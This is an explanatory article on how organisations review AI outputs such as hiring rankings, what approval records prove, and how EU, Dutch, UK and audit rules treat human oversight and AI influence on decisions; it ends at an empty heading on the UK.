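# Human review of AI outputs in organisational decisions: who approved, what changed, and whether the output shaped the decision

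## What is reviewed, by whom, and what counts as a record

Human review of AI outputs is the examination, by a person with the power to change the result, of what an AI system produces for an organisation about a case. The output may be a score, rank, classification, recommendation, draft or summary. The arrangement is commonly called "human in the loop" when no output can take effect until a person approves it. Employers, benefit agencies, lenders, health insurers, platform companies and software teams use such outputs in their decisions, and they often state that a person reviews the output first. That statement does not establish whether the person examined anything, or whether the output determined the decision regardless. Outsiders can usually find out only from the decision record, which is the stored account of one decision, and after a few months the same is true of the organisation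 itself.

### A hiring case

An employer advertises one post and receives 200 applications. A tool scores each application's fit from 0 to 100 and sorts the list by score. A recruiter works from the sorted list to shortlist ten people, and a manager interviews them and hires one. Under the employer's policy, a person reviews all AI outputs. The employer seems at first to have followed this policy at both stages, since one person chose the shortlist and another chose the hire.

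Suppose the applicant in 140th place asks whether the ranking is why she didn't get an interview. The employer's file holds the advertisement, ten CVs, the manager's interview notes and two approvals with names and times, which aren't enough to answer her. To do so, the employer would need the list as the recruiter saw it that day, because the tool may produce a different order if someone runs it again after an update. The employer would also need some record of which applications the recruiter opened, where the ten who went through were on the list, why the recruiter chose them, and whether the manager received the scores with the CVs.

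Even a file this full can leave it unclear whether the tool's ranking influenced the shortlist. If the shortlist is the tool's top ten, the recruiter may have copied it, or may have read all 200 applications and chosen the same ten because the tool scores applicants on qualifications that any recruiter would look for. If the recruiter took nine of the top ten and added the applicant in 14th place, the shortlist departs from the ranking but may still have been influenced by it, because the recruiter might never have reached that applicant had the tool placed him 150th.

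### Informed, supported, shaped

An output can influence a decision in several ways. It informed the decision if the decision-maker saw it, supported the decision if the decision-maker cited it as a reason, and shaped the decision if the result would have been different without it. These are working distinctions, not settled legal terms, and the wording used by statutes and courts varies. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise focused on practice, examining how organisations' implementation of human oversight affects its effectiveness in automated decisions, and expressly offered no legal interpretation.

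In the hiring case, the three relations do not always occur together. The ranking informed the recruiter's shortlist, but did not shape it if the recruiter would have picked the same ten from an unsorted pile. If the manager makes up her mind in the interview and then cites a high score in the hiring note, the ranking supported her decision but did not shape it. It is harder to spot when the ranking shapes a hire without informing the manager. A manager who neither sees nor mentions a score still chooses from ten people whom the ranking may have brought to the top, while the strongest candidate's application goes unread in 60th place. According to TechTarget, a trade publication on business software, a person makes the final decision in much AI-supported work, but may base it on a summary, a score or a shortened list instead of the raw record.

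Shaping is the hardest of these relations to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the output. If the recruiter had not had the tool, they might have read all 200 applications, read only the first 50 to arrive, or run a keyword search, and each procedure could have produced a different shortlist. A claim that the ranking shaped the decision is vague until it specifies which of these alternatives the actual result is being compared with. It must also specify which result it means. The ranking may have determined who got an interview, which is what matters to the applicant in 140th place, but made no difference to who got the job, if the person hired would have made any reasonable shortlist.

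### Who reviews, and at what point

The reviewer examines the output, and the approver authorises the decision and answers for it. One person may do both. In the hiring case, the manager approves the hire, but the recruiter reviews the ranking and in effect approves 190 rejections that nobody else looks at. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary framework, also describes the people in an oversight scheme by role rather than as individuals. In its worked hiring example, a hiring manager uses a fit score to decide whom to invite and must also judge, for each applicant, whether the score is fit to use. Writing the roles down exposed a risk that two designated overseers could each leave the matter to the other.

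Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority or expertise, either because a stated rule requires it or because the reviewer chooses to. An override is a final decision that differs from what the output recommended. Overrides are easy to identify when the output is a yes-or-no recommendation, but harder when it is a ranking. Suppose an employer uses a tool's ranking of applicants to shortlist ten people. The tool didn't recommend any particular ten, so the employer has to decide whether shortlisting the 14th-ranked applicant counts as an override. Until it does, a count of overrides means little.

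Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, or to miss what it failed to flag. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines it more briefly as over-reliance on automated recommendations. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes an older and fuller definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people make errors because they use automated cues as a shortcut in place of vigilant information seeking. A commission error is following the output when it is wrong, as when a recruiter shortlists the applicant the tool ranked third, who lacks a licence that the job requires. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not detect it, as when the tool garbles a scanned CV without warning and the recruiter passes over the low-scoring applicant without opening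 the file.

The definition concerns whether the person checks the output, so a recruiter who reads the applications and then follows a correct ranking shows no bias. Some unchecked approvals also have causes other than bias in this sense. A recruiter with one hour for 200 applications will rely on the ranking however sceptical she is, and training her to be more sceptical will not give her more time to check it.

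Review can take place before a decision takes effect, after someone complains, or across many decisions at once. A recruiter who reads the applications before the rejection emails go out can still prevent an error. Review after a complaint starts with one case, after any error has been made. Once someone else holds the post, the employer can correct the file or invite the applicant to apply again, but it cannot restore the lost chance. Only people who suspect that something went wrong will complain, and a rejected applicant may not know that a tool ranked her. Loring and Baptista (2026), lawyers at the US firm Jones Walker, add in *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One* that someone with a right to contest an output may still get no useful explanation and no way to reach anyone with authority to reconsider.

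Monitoring many decisions can reveal faults that are hard to see in a single file. In the hiring example of Gaube and colleagues, a tool transcribes recorded interviews and scores the answers. Poor audio causes transcription errors, more often for applicants whose first language is not English. A hiring manager who looks at one low score may be unable to tell a weak answer from a bad transcript, unless the software also reports audio quality. A technician who compares scores across groups of applicants over time can see the pattern, and a compliance officer can then judge whether it amounts to unfairness. But the technician cannot tell from the totals whether a particular applicant should have had an interview. Loring and Baptista see this as a reason not to call every such activity "human review". Advance approval may prevent a harm, monitoring may detect it, and later correction may contain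 it.

### The control as stated and the control in operation

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes three levels at which auditors assess a control in *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness*. Design concerns whether the control could achieve its objective, and implementation concerns whether the organisation has put it into operation. Operating effectiveness depends on who applied the control, how consistently, and whether they did so at the relevant times. A well-designed control still fails in operation if the person performing it lacks the necessary competence or authority, and good operation cannot make up for a bad design. For example, if an employer has its recruiter double-check only the ten shortlisted applications, the check is badly designed because even a careful recruiter cannot find applicants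 who were wrongly ranked below those ten.

Loring and Baptista apply the idea to AI but divide it slightly differently, into the stated control, the operating control and evidence of operation. The stated control is what a policy, contract or assessment says must happen. The operating control is the mechanism that makes it happen in daily work. In the hiring case, that would mean a trained recruiter with access to the applications, time to read them and real freedom to depart from the ranking, and a workflow that holds back rejections until she has finished. Evidence of operation is the record that the mechanism worked, in one case or over a period. The record is no substitute for the mechanism, because an employer can document a useless review in great detail and a good recruiter can review well without writing anything down.

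Their example of a stated control is the policy line "AI generated outputs shall be subject to human review." The line may be accurate. They propose testing any such line against eight elements, and in the hiring case each element raises questions that the line does not answer.

| Element | Open questions in the hiring case |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Does review start for every ranked list, or only when a score looks odd? Does an update to the tool start a fresh check? |
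| Actor | Is the reviewer the recruiter, the manager, or someone in human resources? |
| Information | Does the reviewer see the applications, or only scores and summaries? |
| Authority | Can the reviewer set the ranking aside without paying for it in missed targets? |
| Timing | Does review come before the rejections go out? |
| Evidence | What will the employer have on file beyond the approval? |
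| Response | If the tool misread a batch of applications, who can suspend it, and who goes back to the people already rejected? |
| Feedback | Does an error in this round change the tool, the training or the instructions for the next? |

The answers also go out of date. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, argues that a system can keep its approval and its place on the risk register while a provider's update, a new data source or the habits of the people around it change its practical role. Staff come to defer to a tool that was introduced as decision support, and the sign-off becomes a formality. Erpenbach offers no case data, but the ranking tool can illustrate the argument. Suppose the employer approved it to set the order in which the recruiter reads applications. Applications then double, and the recruiter stops at the first screen of results. Being placed on the second screen now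 amounts to rejection, but nobody has reviewed the original approval.

### What a name and a timestamp prove

An approval entry typically consists of a user name, the word "approved", a date and a time. It is good evidence that someone using those credentials approved the case at that moment. A recruiter could read all 200 applications over two days, take notes and approve ten, or could approve the first ten names on the list within a minute. The entry would be the same in both cases, apart from the time of day.

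The point has a simple form in probability. An entry supports the claim that someone examined the output only if the entry is likelier to exist when examination took place than when it did not:

P(entry | examined) / P(entry | not examined) > 1

If the software requires an approval before a case can move forward, every completed case has an approval entry. Among completed cases, the probability of an entry is therefore 1 whether or not anyone examined the output. The likelihood ratio is also 1, so the entry provides no information about whether an examination took place.

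The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies. *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2013), written by its staff, states that verifying a manager's sign-off on a review of accounts provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review is effective. It directs auditors to examine the steps the reviewer took, the information used, the conclusions reached and any corrective action, as well as the reviewer's competence and authority. In its worked example, controllers at four branches compare each month's expenses with the previous year and the forecast, and investigate differences above a set threshold. The auditor obtains the same information, repeats the comparison and checks whether the controller caught the differences the auditor found.

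Under the same guidance, auditors test any system-generated report that a review relies on. This matters for AI because a recruiter who checks the ranking by reading the tool's own summaries of the applications has only compared one of the tool's outputs with another.

The PCAOB's auditing standard, *AS 2201*, ranks tests of a control by the evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking staff, observing them at work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking staff is never sufficient alone. The standard also allows an auditor to conclude that a control is failing on less evidence than it takes to conclude that it works. To perform the control again in the hiring case, the employer could ask a second qualified recruiter to read a sample of the 200 applications without the scores and draw up a list. Two competent recruiters may reasonably prefer different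 people, so the comparison would be looser than in accounting, and a few mismatched names would prove little. An outstanding application in 140th place that the first recruiter never opened would be stronger evidence that the review was failing.

A review may have taken place even if the file contains little evidence of it. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors can test some controls that leave no documents by combining questions to staff with observation and other tests. But an employer will struggle to show that a recruiter read carefully if the recruiter recorded nothing. TechTarget distinguishes the usual audit trail, which records who acted, when, and whether they approved, from a "decision trail", which records what the reviewer saw and what they accepted, edited, rejected or escalated. How much an organisation should record depends on the stakes, and Loring and Baptista would not require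 a formal record for every AI-assisted email.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Controlled experiments come closest to showing whether an output shaped a decision. Researchers can show a ranking to some participants, withhold it from others and compare their choices, though in most such studies no real applicant's job depends on the result. Logs from working systems cover many real decisions. They can show how often people departed from the output and sometimes how long they took, but seldom what a person would have decided without the output. Surveys collect what staff and managers report about review, so they are better evidence of the controls an organisation says it has than of how those controls work in practice. Official auditors can compare a policy with the case files and question the people who handled the cases. Investigators and courts can compel an organisation to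 hand over records that no researcher would obtain, but only in the disputes that reach them, which are unlikely to be a fair sample of everyday decisions.

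## Who approves, when a case is escalated, and what is written down

Laws, official guidance and published system designs describe how review should work, but they are not evidence of how it works in practice. They determine which people an organisation has to name and which records it has to keep. This matters to anyone who later asks how a decision came about.

### What regulators expect of a reviewer

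The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The restriction does not apply if a person takes a meaningful, rather than token, part in the decision. In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance on what counts as meaningful. Its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), describes the guidance as practical help and groups the relevant factors under people, technology and design, process, and governance. A policy tracker's summary, Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, uses the words "requires" and "mandates", which are stronger than the authority's own description. The authority's March 2025 consultation draft, *Meaningful Human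 Intervention* (2025), has the same four headings, with examples and questions under each. The authority warns that the questions are not a checklist.

The draft's main point about people is that the reviewer, whom the authority calls an assessor, should be able to consider everything relevant to the decision, including facts the algorithm never processed. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker who clocked in later than colleagues, and the assessor notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. If the assessor could not take the appointment into account, the decision might still count as solely automated. The assessor also needs to know the subject matter of the decision and, in general terms, how the algorithm reaches its results. In specialised fields such as medicine, few people know both, so the authority suggests a team in which some members judge the case and others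 judge the algorithm.

The questions on technology concern how a screen can push the assessor towards one answer. A risk score shown in red suggests fraud before anyone has read the file, and an assessor who first sees the label "potential fraudster" will tend to interpret the rest of the file as evidence of fraud. A score of 0.5 means little without an explanation of what went into it. Routine is also a problem. The authority suggests mixing randomly chosen people in with those the algorithm selected, so that the assessor cannot assume every case is suspicious. An employer could similarly add a few low-ranked applications, unmarked, to those the recruiter reads.

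Process covers timing, workload, the reviewer's authority and support. The authority sets no minimum time per case, because the right amount depends on what is at stake. It also distinguishes the formal right to overrule an output from the practical ability to do so. In one example, a manager receives an automated alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but nobody has shown her how to change the entry. The EU's data protection supervisor gives a similar example in a 2025 report. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, advisers in that example had authority to override a system's classifications but often could not do so effectively because of heavy workloads, thin training, unclear guidelines and organisational pressure.

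The last heading, governance, covers keeping responsibility with the organisation instead of the individual assessor. The organisation should write down its policy, record the human role in its data protection impact assessment (a study of the risks that a use of personal data creates), train its assessors and monitor what they do. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests counting how often assessors reject the output, as a starting point for further investigation. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation plants wrong outputs to check whether assessors catch them. Of everything in the draft, this comes closest to testing whether the review works in practice, because an assessor who approves without looking will approve the planted errors too.

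The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), covers similar ground in a shorter toolkit page, *Human review*. It expects reviewers to have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge a decision. To be independent, reviewers should be able to influence senior decisions, and the employer should show their reporting lines in job descriptions and in its wider structure. A recruiter with authority to depart from a tool's ranking would still have little independence if her manager chose the tool and her appraisal depended on how fast she filled posts. The ICO also expects manageable caseloads, enough staff, and a way to re-examine decisions if a reviewer turns out to be unreliable.

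Neither regulator says how many cases an hour are too many. That is reasonable for guidance that covers both parking permits and mortgage applications, but it leaves the organisation to decide whether its caseload is manageable. An outsider can dispute that decision only if the organisation has measured how long reviews take.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the provider, which builds a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 14*, overseers must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority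 and support. Annex III lists recruitment tools that filter applications as high-risk, so the employer in the hiring case would be a deployer.

These duties concern what the overseer is able to do. An employer can comply with Article 14 without a person approving each output, since the Act requires measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. No provision sets a rate at which overseers should disagree with the system. Compliance therefore depends heavily on whether the assigned person has real authority, and deployers often have weak proof of it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams tend to offer an organisation chart as proof. It calls instead for evidence consisting of a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, the trigger for intervening, the escalation route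 and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies a person by matching their face or another bodily feature against a database. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent, trained and authorised people must each verify and confirm it separately. Recital 73 in the Act's preamble (copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) allows the two to come from different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator. Under *Article 14*, national or EU law may lift the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where legislators consider it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because a person can lose their liberty over a false match in those fields.

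How much protection a second verifier adds depends on whether she forms her own view. The chance that a false match gets past both people is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed)

If two verifiers would each miss one false match in ten when working alone, and their errors are independent, both will miss one in a hundred. But if the second verifier can see the first one's confirmation and accepts 80% of the false matches the first missed, both will miss eight in a hundred, so the second check removes only a fifth of the remaining errors. The word "separately" suggests independent checks, but Article 14 does not explicitly require the second person to work without knowing the first person's answer.

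None of this binds deployers yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, which covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, according to the online edition of *Article 14* at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Omnibus kept the duty to assign competent overseers, which still appears in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

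### When a case goes to someone more senior

Written escalation rules usually use some combination of four triggers: the system's confidence in its output is low, the stakes are high, the decision would be hard to undo, or people disagree with the output or with each other.

Each trigger has a weakness. A confidence trigger catches only the errors to which the system gave low confidence, and a tool that garbles a scanned CV may score the remaining text with high confidence. Triggers based on stakes or irreversibility don't depend on the system's confidence score, but they can cover almost every case. Rejections are hard to undo, and if the employer sent all 190 of them to a named approver for five minutes each, the reviews would take nearly 16 hours for a single vacancy. A disagreement trigger works only if the reviewer forms her own view of the case.

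Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, turn three of the four triggers into a working design. In their system for security teams at financial firms, AI agents sort alerts, gather evidence, draft reports and recommend actions. The system assigns each action to one of three tiers according to the action's type and severity, the system's confidence and whether the action is reversible.

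| Tier | Actions covered | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reversible steps such as summarising an alert or looking up a known threat | None; the system acts alone |
| 2 | Medium-impact actions, actions that depend on confidence, reversible containment, draft notices to a regulator | An analyst countersigns |
| 3 | Severe, hard-to-reverse, customer-affecting or legally binding actions | A named person approves and records a justification |

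In one worked example, an email appears to impersonate a client and asks for a transfer of €184,000. The agent rates the severity as medium and its confidence as 0.71. It recommends holding the payment and drafting an incident notification, both of which the firm can reverse. The case falls into Tier 2, and the workflow stops until an analyst countersigns.

The example also shows how much depends on the tier a case is assigned. If the email is genuine, the hold delays a real client's payment, and an effect on customers is one of the criteria for Tier 3. The coordinating AI agent chooses the tier, so the system that produced the finding also sets how closely a person will review it. The agent must log its reasons, but the log helps only if someone reads it. Fatouros and colleagues propose to test the routing against cases that people have labelled with the correct tier, and would accept an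 average score of 0.9 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and unnecessary escalations. They have not yet run the test, and they claim no validation in live operation.

Their routing rule does not send disagreements to anyone else, although an analyst can reject a finding and the log will record the rejection. If a countersignature rule lacks that step, and one analyst doubts a finding while a colleague does not, the outcome may depend on who is on shift.

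### The cost of saying no

A disagreement trigger makes agreeing with the AI output easier than overriding it if agreement takes one click while an override takes a written reason, a form or a supervisor's consent. The effect is clearest for a reviewer who wants to get the case right but also has a queue to clear.

Take a yes-or-no decision. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the output is wrong, V the value she places on a correct decision over an incorrect one, and c the extra cost of an override. Following the output gives her a correct decision with probability 1 − p, and overriding it gives her one with probability p. She overrides only if

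pV − c > (1 − p)V, which means p > ½ + c / 2V

If overriding is no more burdensome than approving, she overrides whenever she thinks the output is more likely wrong than right. Suppose a correct decision is worth 20 minutes of work to her and an override takes six minutes of extra paperwork. The threshold then rises to 65%. When she puts the chance of error between 50% and 65%, she approves the output even though she believes it is probably wrong. Fear of punishment also adds to c, so it has the same effect.

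The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites a Polish case in which fear seems to have discouraged staff from overriding an algorithm. Public employment offices introduced the algorithm to profile unemployed people, and the staff handbook stated that the system recorded every change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska, in a paper published in 2022, found that staff rarely went against the algorithm. One adviser recalled the trainer warning staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". This is an account of one programme, and low override rates can have other causes, but the adviser's recollection suggests that the record meant to make overrides accountable also discouraged them.

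Regulators' wording can produce the same imbalance if an organisation implements only part of it. The ICO expects organisations to log overrides with the reasons for each, and that line sets no matching requirement for agreements. Elsewhere on the page, it asks them to log human review decisions more generally, with the considerations behind the final decision. An employer that builds only the override log makes its recruiters explain their decisions only when they depart from the ranking. The Dutch draft is more balanced because it expects trained assessors to be able to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting one.

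Asking reviewers for reasons both when they agree and when they disagree brings c close to zero, but reviewers who must explain hundreds of routine agreements will soon paste in the same sentence. An organisation could instead ask for reasons on a random sample of agreements, which would take less work but close only part of the gap.

Requiring a supervisor's consent for an override is a stronger form of the same pressure, and some child-welfare screening does this. A second look at overrides can catch a reviewer's own prejudice, which the Dutch authority also treats as a risk, so *EU AI Act human oversight*, an online explainer, goes too far when it argues that an overseer whose manager reviews each override as an exception is not exercising authority. But a second look is equally justified when a reviewer agrees with a biased output, and an organisation that checks only overrides is assuming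 that the system is more reliable than the reviewer.

### Who takes the blame

A named approver may be held responsible for decisions she had little power to change. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish argued that in an automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the system, despite having had only limited control over it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the crew had to handle a situation that years of automated flying had poorly prepared them for.

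In the hiring case, the employer chose the tool, set the deadline and gave the recruiter one hour for 200 applications. If the tool ranked good candidates too low, the file will name her as the person who rejected 190 applicants, but it may not record who set the one-hour limit. According to the Dutch draft, the researchers Ben Green and Ben Wagner warn that organisations can blame assessors for harm caused by the choice to deploy an algorithm or by its bad design.

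There are still reasons to name an approver. A reviewer who will never have to answer for an approval has less reason to read the file, and an applicant needs someone to complain to. The Dutch authority would protect assessors from punishment for honest mistakes, while still letting the organisation judge the quality of their work and attach consequences to wrong decisions. Whether that works depends on what the approver could have done. Accountability can make a recruiter more careful but, like training, it cannot give her more time. A fair record would therefore also name whoever set the caseload and whoever approved the tool.

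### What the AI Act's logs capture

Article 12 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to build high-risk systems that automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, to monitor the system after it goes on sale, and to let the deployer monitor it in use. Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The December 2027 and August 2028 dates also apply to these duties. Colorado has its own reviewer and retention rules, which are discussed with its legal test of influence.

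These logs mainly record system events. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. It does not require a record of what those people looked at or why they were satisfied. Under Recital 73, an automatic log entry may be enough to record the two separate verifications.

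In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), who work at the travel technology company Amadeus, read more into the general duty. They built a tool that finds gaps in companies' answers to compliance questionnaires. Their list of mandatory log fields contains the system's identity, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. The list is sensible for an engineer, but Article 12 does not set it out for high-risk systems in general. They also count it as a fault if a log does not show which version of the system produced an output. An employer would need that information to reconstruct last spring's ranking.

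Yet a log with every field on their list would omit the reviewer's judgement. It could show that a recruiter had the ranking open at ten o'clock, but another record would have to show whether she read the applications, what she thought of them before she saw the scores, and why she passed over the applicant in 140th place. Also, if the applicant learns nine months later that a tool ranked her, an employer that kept its logs for only the minimum period may already have deleted the ranking in line with the Act.

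### A complete record for one applicant

Suppose the employer keeps enough records to answer her. It cannot have a recruiter read all 200 applications closely, so the recruiter reads the 30 highest-ranked and a random 20 of the other 170, with each score hidden at first. The random sample includes the applicant ranked 140th. Under the employer's escalation rule, a case goes to the head of recruitment if the recruiter would invite someone the tool ranked below 50th. The details below are invented.

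| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Output and version | Score 41 of 100, rank 140 of 200; tool version 3.2, run on 4 May at 09:10; copy of the full ranking kept | Tool's log |
| Reason for reading | Random sample from ranks 31 to 200 | Recruitment software |
| Evidence opened | CV and covering letter, 5 May, 10:02 to 10:09; tool's summary, 10:11 | Recruitment software |
| First view | "Invite. Six years in a similar job, holds the required licence." Saved at 10:09, before the score appeared | Recruiter |
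| Reviewer | P. Hallam, recruiter, trained on the tool in March | Recruitment software and training file |
| Escalation | To T. Okoro, head of recruitment, because the first view was "invite" and the rank was below 50 | Rule in the software |
| Evidence checked on escalation | Original scan of the licence: it expires on 31 May, and the job starts on 1 July | Head of recruitment |
| Change | From "invite" to "do not invite", 5 May, 15:40 | Recruitment software |
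| Reasons | "Licence will have lapsed by the start date and the application mentions no renewal. The low score prompted the check; it is not the reason." | Head of recruitment |
| Approver | M. Reyes, hiring manager, who saw both views and the scan, 6 May | Hiring manager |
| Result | Not invited; email sent on 7 May with the reason and a contact for corrections | Recruitment software |

The employer can use this record to answer the applicant's question. A person read her application and at first wanted to interview her. Her low rank then prompted a second look, which turned up the expiry date on her licence. On this account the ranking did shape the result, because nobody would have checked the licence again without it, but the stated ground is a fact in her own file. If she had already booked her renewal, she can dispute that ground by sending proof. She would not have known to do so if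 the employer had told her only that she ranked 140th.

Most of the decisive entries in the record come from people. The tool's log supplies the score, the rank and the version, but people have to write down the first view and the reasons. The first view is useful because the recruiter saved it before she saw the score, which is one method for measuring the tool's influence. The record still has limits. A file open for seven minutes may have been read for only two, and the head of recruitment may have disliked the application and looked for a reason to refuse it. A careful record makes such things easier to question because someone else can examine the scan, the times and both views.

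It also shows that nobody at the employer opened 150 of the applications. An accurate record for each of those applicants would read "not opened; rejected on rank", which many organisations may not want on file.

### How much is worth recording

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), part of its policy on responsible AI use, requires agencies to state what people must review, who may review it and who gives final approval. Keeping a review log is optional, as is auditing it. For many uses, the state considers an existing act of approval, such as signing off a document or closing a ticket, sufficient without a parallel audit trail. Before release, the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that."

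The document's example is a low-risk internal use that does not affect anyone's rights. The reviewer scans the output and verifies names, dates, amounts, citations and conclusions. For repetitive work such as reading scanned text, checking a sample may be enough. Uses that the state flags as higher-risk need more detailed review requirements and concrete safeguards, but the document does not specify them. The position is hard to fault for an internal memo, because once a clerk has corrected a wrong date and sent the memo, a form confirming the correction would add little.

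The objection is that a sign-off records acceptance of responsibility but not the quality of the review. The US audit regulator's staff reached the same view of managers' sign-offs on company accounts. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil-society group, argued in comments on the Dutch draft that a human's mere presence is not enough and that intervention has to be active, informed, empowered and accountable. Neither was writing about Oregon, but Oregon's pledge covers accountability most fully and contains no question about whether the reviewer had the time or the power to refuse. A reviewer can willingly take responsibility for a document she has not read properly. Elish's argument applies with some force here, since the pledge holds the reviewer responsible for an error whatever the agency's part in it.

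A sensible dividing line is whether the decision affects someone outside the office who might want it explained or reversed. Oregon's distinction between low-risk and higher-risk uses is already close to this. Classifying uses is difficult because a summary that looks like internal paperwork may be the only thing an official reads before refusing a benefit.

Above the line, fuller records have drawbacks, most obviously the time they take. At three minutes of note-taking per application, the sample record would add two and a half hours for the 50 applications the recruiter opened, and ten hours if she did the same for all 200. She could spend that time reading applications instead. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three experts in computer science or psychology checked student answers that an AI had graded. Each participant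 had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer where they expected the AI to fail. The workshops were small and artificial, and were meant to help design better screens, not to measure accuracy. Still, they suggest that requiring full review and full notes for every case may produce worse review than requiring them only for selected cases.

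Detailed logs also let an employer monitor its staff. The times at which a recruiter opened each file help to show whether she read it, and they show her manager how fast she works. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make assessors less willing to question an algorithm openly, and that much depends on how the organisation carries it out and explains it. Under the AI Act, employers that use a high-risk system in the workplace must inform affected workers and their representatives, according to the European Commission's summary of *Article 26*. An employer could go further and promise not to use review logs for individual performance ratings, but that would make it harder to deal with a reviewer who approves everything unread. Fuller logs also give the employer more personal data on 200 applicants.

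The prospect of litigation can lead organisations to keep either fuller or thinner records. A court may order an employer to disclose its records, and a log in which a recruiter approved 40 shortlists in under a minute each would help a rejected applicant's lawyer considerably. An employer that foresees this may keep as little as the law allows, or may teach reviewers to write reasons with a judge in mind, which makes the reasons less useful for finding faults in the tool. But an employer with only a name and a timestamp has little evidence to answer an applicant who claims that nobody read her application. The sample record would help the employer defend its handling of the one file that a person read, but it could be used against the employer over the 150 unopened files. Whether fuller records are a liability therefore depends largely on how much review took place.

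## Legal tests of whether an AI output shaped a decision

An employer's records must prove different things depending on where the applicant lives. In the EU, the UK and California, the relevant rules apply when too little human judgement went into a decision. In Colorado, they apply when the AI output had more than a trivial effect on the result, and a person's involvement does not automatically exempt the decision.

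### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, state their case and contest the result.

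Under the 2018 joint guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities, a decision can be based "solely" on automated processing even if somebody clicked "approve". The standard for the reviewer's authority, competence and attention to the relevant facts is much the same as in the later Dutch guidance. The GDPR also requires organisations to be able to demonstrate their compliance, so an employer that relies on its recruiter's involvement should have evidence of it.

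Even on this reading, the test is all or nothing. A recruiter might read an application properly and then give the tool's score nine-tenths of the weight. Article 22 probably would not apply, because a person took a meaningful part, even though the score largely determined the result.

The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated their credit score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

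The Court of Justice relied partly on the referring German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost every case when the applicant had a low score. It also reasoned that there would be a gap in legal protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe the applicant no explanation of an automated decision, and the bank generally could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

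The Court set no threshold for "draws strongly". A high refusal rate among people with low scores suggests strong reliance but does not prove it, because a bank that investigated every applicant itself might find that most could not repay and refuse almost as many. It is also unclear how far the judgment extends to a single organisation. SCHUFA and the bank were separate, and each could say the other was responsible. An employer that runs a ranking tool for its own vacancies already answers for the outcome, so that reason for the ruling does not apply. The Court's other concern, that organisations could get round Article 22 by describing the score as mere preparation, applies equally to a recruiter who always follows the tool's ranking.

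### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

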